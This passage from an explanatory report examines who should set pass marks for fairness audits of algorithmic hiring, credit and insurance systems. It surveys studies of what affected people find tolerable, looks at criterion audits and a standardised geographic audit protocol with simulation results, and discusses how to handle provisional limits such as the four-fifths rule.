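An auditor has usually seen more systems than any one client and can match the test to the size of the sample. The main objection to letting auditors set the pass mark is that their clients pay them. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam and colleagues warn that almost nothing stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win business. Companies can then go "opinion shopping", looking for the auditor most likely to approve. If one firm requires an impact ratio of 0.9 and another requires 0.8, a company with a ratio of 0.84 has a reason to hire the second. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but they work under long-established independence rules and public oversight.

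An outside reviewer can see confidential data and set a limit that suits one system, as Upstart's monitor did. But its power depends on the agreement that appointed it, and its limit binds only the company it reviews, so competitors may use a different one. A standards body could set the same limit for a whole industry and define how to measure compliance, but it has no public mandate to decide how much inequality is acceptable.

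Regulators have the best claim to set the pass mark and can bind every company, but they have mostly avoided choosing one. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that regulatory plans in Europe and the United States promise accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias, and show little tolerance for unfairness of any kind, even though developers eventually have to trade one goal against another. A regulator that published a pass mark would have to say openly that some disparity is acceptable, which may be one reason so few have done it.

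The people an AI system affects have a strong claim to be heard, because they bear the harm that a lenient pass mark allows. But they disagree about both what to measure and what the number should be.

### What people say they would accept

Few studies have asked affected people for a number. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) recruited 18 people without AI expertise to judge a credit-rating model. In one-hour individual sessions, participants explored eight fairness metrics and said how large a difference they would tolerate. The average was 9.28% for differences between groups, such as men and women, and 13.00% for subgroups defined by several characteristics at once.

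The individual answers for groups ranged from 0% to 30%. Nine of the 18 participants would have accepted the 8-point gap in the first section's example. Three of the 18 would have found a 5-point limit too lenient, and nine would have said the same of a 10-point limit.

The same research team's later study, *I think this is fair*, found the stricter averages of 3.2% to 6% mentioned in the first section. Participants tolerated less unfairness when they thought it would do more harm. But many of the percentages they chose don't describe gaps in selection rates. Some limit how often a person's result may change when one feature changes, and the researchers acknowledge that percentages may not be comparable across metrics. The study is therefore better evidence that people want strict limits than that they want a parity difference below 6 points.

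In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), another 18 people wrote 47 fairness criteria of their own, also for credit ratings. Most tolerances were between 0% and 20%. Sixteen participants set a single cut-off for each criterion. The other two rejected single cut-offs and set several levels for different situations.

| Study | Participants | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
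| Luo and colleagues | 18 | Average of 9.28% for groups and 13.00% for subgroups |
| *I think this is fair* | 26 | Averages of 3.2% to 6% for the most common pairings of a feature and a standard metric |
| *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* | 18 | Mostly 0% to 20% |

All three samples are small, and all three studies concern credit, so they can't supply a limit for hiring or insurance. Other research suggests that the answers would change with the setting:

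- In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants who had to choose between fairness and accuracy preferred accuracy in every scenario except the one about jobs.
- *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) found that people preferred identical treatment when two groups performed equally or when they had no information about performance. When the groups performed differently, people tended to prefer models that preserved the difference.
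- A US poll in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) asked how to share out transport vouchers for court hearings when Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average. The most common choice matched the make-up of the population, but many people wanted to give Black residents more.
- For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), researchers interviewed 40 people, mainly in Denmark, including job seekers, recruiters and employers. Interviewees thought fairness meant judging individuals on their qualifications, and they trusted the system's lists without much thought about bias.

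A panel of affected people would also need a way to settle disagreements. Luo and colleagues put their participants into three teams to agree on a metric, though not on a tolerance. One team relied mainly on majority votes and chose one metric for general use and another for handling complaints. A second team required unanimity and deadlocked before trying a compromise. Agreeing on a number would probably be no easier, so a regulator could treat the panel's answers as evidence of what people find harmful and make the final decision itself.

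### Criteria written before the audit

Lam and colleagues propose the "criterion audit" to address opinion shopping and inconsistent audits. An independent auditor checks a system against published criteria drawn from a law or standard, and the system passes only if it meets all of them. Each criterion must be something the auditor can observe or verify.

The auditor first learns how the system works. The company then submits documents as evidence, and the auditor verifies them, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a report that shows whether the system met each criterion, and certifies the result.

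In the version for New York City's hiring law, the company tests its own tool and the auditor reviews the work. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who ran the tests themselves would be too close to judge them impartially, but they concede that direct testing may be better protection against rubber-stamping. The criteria cover the analysis of disparities, the company's internal controls and its assessment of risks. These are some of them:

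| Subject | Evidence the company must provide | What the auditor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reasons why the dataset is suitable | Whether the reasons are good enough |
| Selection | Reasons for the cut-off that counts as being selected | Whether the cut-off reflects real use |
| Impact ratio below 0.8 | A justification for the group's disadvantage | Whether to accept the justification |
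| Uncertainty | Standard errors or error bars for the ratios | Whether the results are reliable enough |
| Internal control | A person or committee responsible for disparities, with influence over the product | Whether that influence is real |

If a tool's ratio is below 0.8, the company must therefore explain why, but the tool doesn't automatically fail the audit. Suppose a tool for warehouse jobs has a ratio of 0.72 for women, and the company says that fewer women hold a forklift licence. One auditor might accept figures on licences, while another might ask whether new staff need the licence at all. The tool could pass with the first auditor and fail with the second, even though both applied the same criterion.

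The definition requires criteria that let an auditor reach an "unambiguous" opinion. That works for a criterion such as calculating standard errors, but much less well for one that requires a justification. Lam and colleagues accept that auditors must make such judgements, and they call for training and accreditation. They say auditors now learn mostly on the job.

All six authors work for BABL AI, the audit firm whose "passed" verdicts appeared in the section on New York. Publishing the criteria is better than issuing an unexplained pass, because a critic can see that 0.8 is the trigger, argue for 0.9, and ask to read the justification.

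### Standardising the procedure

Jafta and colleagues go further and divide the decisions between the regulator and the auditor. Their protocol is for decisions about people in different places, such as credit and insurance, and has six steps:

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparability | Choose the features that make two people comparable, with a reason for each | Regulator, with specialists and affected people |
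| 2. Fair world | State how much outcomes may vary by place under a fair system | Regulator |
| 3. Background models | Map where the protected group lives and how the chosen features vary by place, without using the outcomes | Auditor |
| 4. Disparity | Calculate a range of plausible values instead of a single score | Auditor |
| 5. Calibration | Compare the result with what a fair system would produce in the same population | Auditor |
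| 6. Report | Give the verdict, the choices made in steps 1 and 2, and the limits of the conclusion | Auditor, reporting to the regulator |

The regulator must complete the first two steps before anyone examines the outcomes. Both involve value judgements that data can't settle. Location is a legitimate factor in the price of flood insurance, for example, but lowering someone's credit score because they live in a poor neighbourhood penalises them for other people's disadvantage.

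Step 2 is harder because outcomes can cluster for legitimate reasons, such as a local shortage of jobs, and those clusters may overlap by chance with the places where a protected group lives. If the regulator allows no local variation, auditors will mistake these clusters for discrimination, but if it allows any pattern, they will miss real discrimination. The regulator chooses a level in between by setting how fine a grid to lay over the map. A finer grid accepts more local variation as fair.

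To test the protocol, the researchers simulated cities of 800 residents, some with fair decision systems and some with unfair ones. They set a threshold that 5% of fair systems would exceed in cities without innocent clusters, and then applied it to cities that had them. They compared this borrowed threshold with one calibrated on each city:

| Auditor's information | Systems flagged | Borrowed threshold | Calibrated on the city |
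|---|---|---|---|
| True values known | Fair | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| True values known | Unfair | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| Values estimated, as in a real audit | Fair | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Values estimated, as in a real audit | Unfair | 27.4% | 22.4% |

Calibration greatly reduced false findings, but it also made audits miss more unfair systems. Detections fell by about a third when the auditor knew where the protected group lives and how people compare on the chosen features, and by about a fifth when the auditor had to estimate these values. Even with the borrowed threshold, a realistic audit found little more than a quarter of the unfair systems, so Jafta and colleagues warn that passing this audit is only weak evidence of fairness.

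A borrowed threshold can fail a fair system and pass an unfair one, as it does in two of the simulated cities, which the researchers picked to illustrate the problem. City A's system is fair and scores 0.0468 on their measure of disparity, above the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 but below the city's own threshold of 0.0508. City B's system is unfair and scores 0.0405, below the borrowed threshold but above the city's own threshold of 0.0396.

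Larger samples didn't solve the problem, because they measure each city more precisely without making the cities more alike. With the true values known, the borrowed threshold flagged 25.0% of fair systems in cities of 400 people and 17.8% in cities of 1,600.

The protocol still requires someone to choose numbers. In a separate test with known true values, the audit found 46.6% of unfair systems with a three-by-three grid, but only 14.6% with a five-by-five grid. With a two-by-two grid, it found 55.0% but also flagged 10.4% of fair systems. The regulator's choice of grid can therefore matter as much as the choice between lenient and strict tolerances. Jafta and colleagues also fix the intended rate of false findings at 5%.

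The protocol also tests only for statistical significance, so with enough data it could flag a disparity too small to matter. For graded outcomes such as insurance premiums, the method can ignore differences below a chosen tolerance, but the researchers set it to zero. Someone who wanted to use the tolerance would still have to decide how large a difference in premiums is acceptable.

### The case for a predictable line

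Jafta and colleagues conclude that regulators should standardise the procedure rather than the number. The obvious objection, which is also the main argument for the four-fifths rule, is that companies and the public need a predictable line. A rejected applicant can also understand a limit of 0.8 far more easily than a simulated fair world.

The protocol makes the threshold somewhat predictable, because a company can run the same calculation on its own data if the regulator publishes its choices for steps 1 and 2. But the calculation requires data on outcomes, so the company can't know the threshold until it has tried the system, and the threshold may change when the company enters another city.

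The researchers advise against fixed thresholds for disparity measures calculated on geographical data. As the first section noted, this advice may not apply to a plain impact ratio. A regulator could still publish a limit for, say, approval rates in consumer credit, and let a lender that misses it explain any legitimate local cause.

But even with a published limit, audit results can be hard to predict if the procedure is undecided. In the previous section's example, a system with a true ratio of 0.78 had either a 2% or an 88% chance of passing at a limit of 0.8, depending on who had the burden of proof. Companies need to know the metric, the comparison group and the burden of proof as well as the limit.

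Where no single limit suits every population, the regulator can fix the acceptable rate of error instead. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor's choice of threshold corresponds to a rate of false positives or false negatives. A regulator could require that an audit wrongly flag no more than 5% of fair systems, and let the auditor calculate the threshold to meet that limit. Every company would then have the same protection from false findings, even though their thresholds would differ.

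### Handling a provisional limit

Until a regulator sets a limit, an auditor may have to use a provisional one, most likely 0.8. A reviewer who thinks 0.8 is too lenient can respond in several ways.

The mildest option is to ask for written reasons for the chosen limit. Suppose a tool that screens tenants approves 60% of the favoured group. If the limit on the ratio of approval rates is 0.8, the tool can pass while approving only 48% of another group, which is 120 fewer people in every 1,000. Citing "industry practice" doesn't explain why that gap is acceptable. A useful answer would explain where the number came from, why it suits housing and what drawbacks a stricter limit would have.

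The reviewer can also insist that the company and its auditor set the limit before they see any results. Jafta and colleagues suggest a time-stamped audit plan, which has the same purpose as registering a clinical trial in advance. The plan should specify the groups and the data as well as the limit. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a ratio of 0.78 could still get a pass by regrouping people or choosing data from another period.

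An advance commitment works only if its wording leaves no room for choice. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims about AI models that developers have made smaller, shows the danger in a field other than fairness. Its plan set a margin of 2 percentage points and added that the researchers would also use a claim's own margin "when it states one". Their interpretation of this clause raised the number of claims below their planning threshold from 1 of 12 to 5. A further ruling reduced it to 4, the figure they published. They later concluded that their interpretation was wrong, because none of the sources had stated a margin. A fairness plan that promised "0.8, or the sector's usual limit" would have the same problem.

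Testing other limits takes little work once the auditor has the data. Jafta and colleagues recommend reporting the verdict under slightly looser and stricter versions of the regulator's assumptions, and an auditor can do the same with the limit. The system in the first section, which has a ratio of 0.84, would pass at 0.80 and fail at 0.85 and 0.90. A system with a ratio of 0.95 would pass at all three, so there would be no need to argue about which to use. The limit in the plan should still determine the official verdict, because otherwise the company could quote whichever result it prefers.

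A provisional limit also needs an end date. The targets that Meta negotiated for housing adverts tightened twice in their first year, whereas the four-fifths rule dates from 1972 and is still in use. For the tenant-screening tool, a reviewer might set limits of 0.80 this year, 0.85 next year and 0.90 the year after. If the favoured group's rate stayed at 60%, the lowest acceptable rate for other groups would rise from 48% to 51% and then 54%. The limit should tighten automatically unless the reviewer gives reasons for a delay, because otherwise the company could keep the looser limit just by waiting. If the company must prove compliance, it may also need more data each time the limit tightens.

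Overriding the limit takes legal or contractual authority, which many reviewers lack. Upstart was able to reject its monitor's limit on lost accuracy, and the firm that checked Meta's results had no say over the targets. A reviewer without this authority may still be able to refuse to endorse the result. Financial auditors can issue a "disclaimer of opinion", in which they explain why they are withholding a verdict. Lam and colleagues note that AI auditing has no widely accepted equivalent. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest that regulators approve auditors, make them disclose their financial relationships, and order a new assessment after a major change to the system or a serious incident.

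A reviewer who tightens the limit after seeing the results can make almost any company fail, and a company that waits for the results before setting its own limit can make itself pass. Unless the original choice broke the rules or the harm is urgent, it is fairer to apply the stricter limit from the next audit and publish the current result against both the old and new limits.
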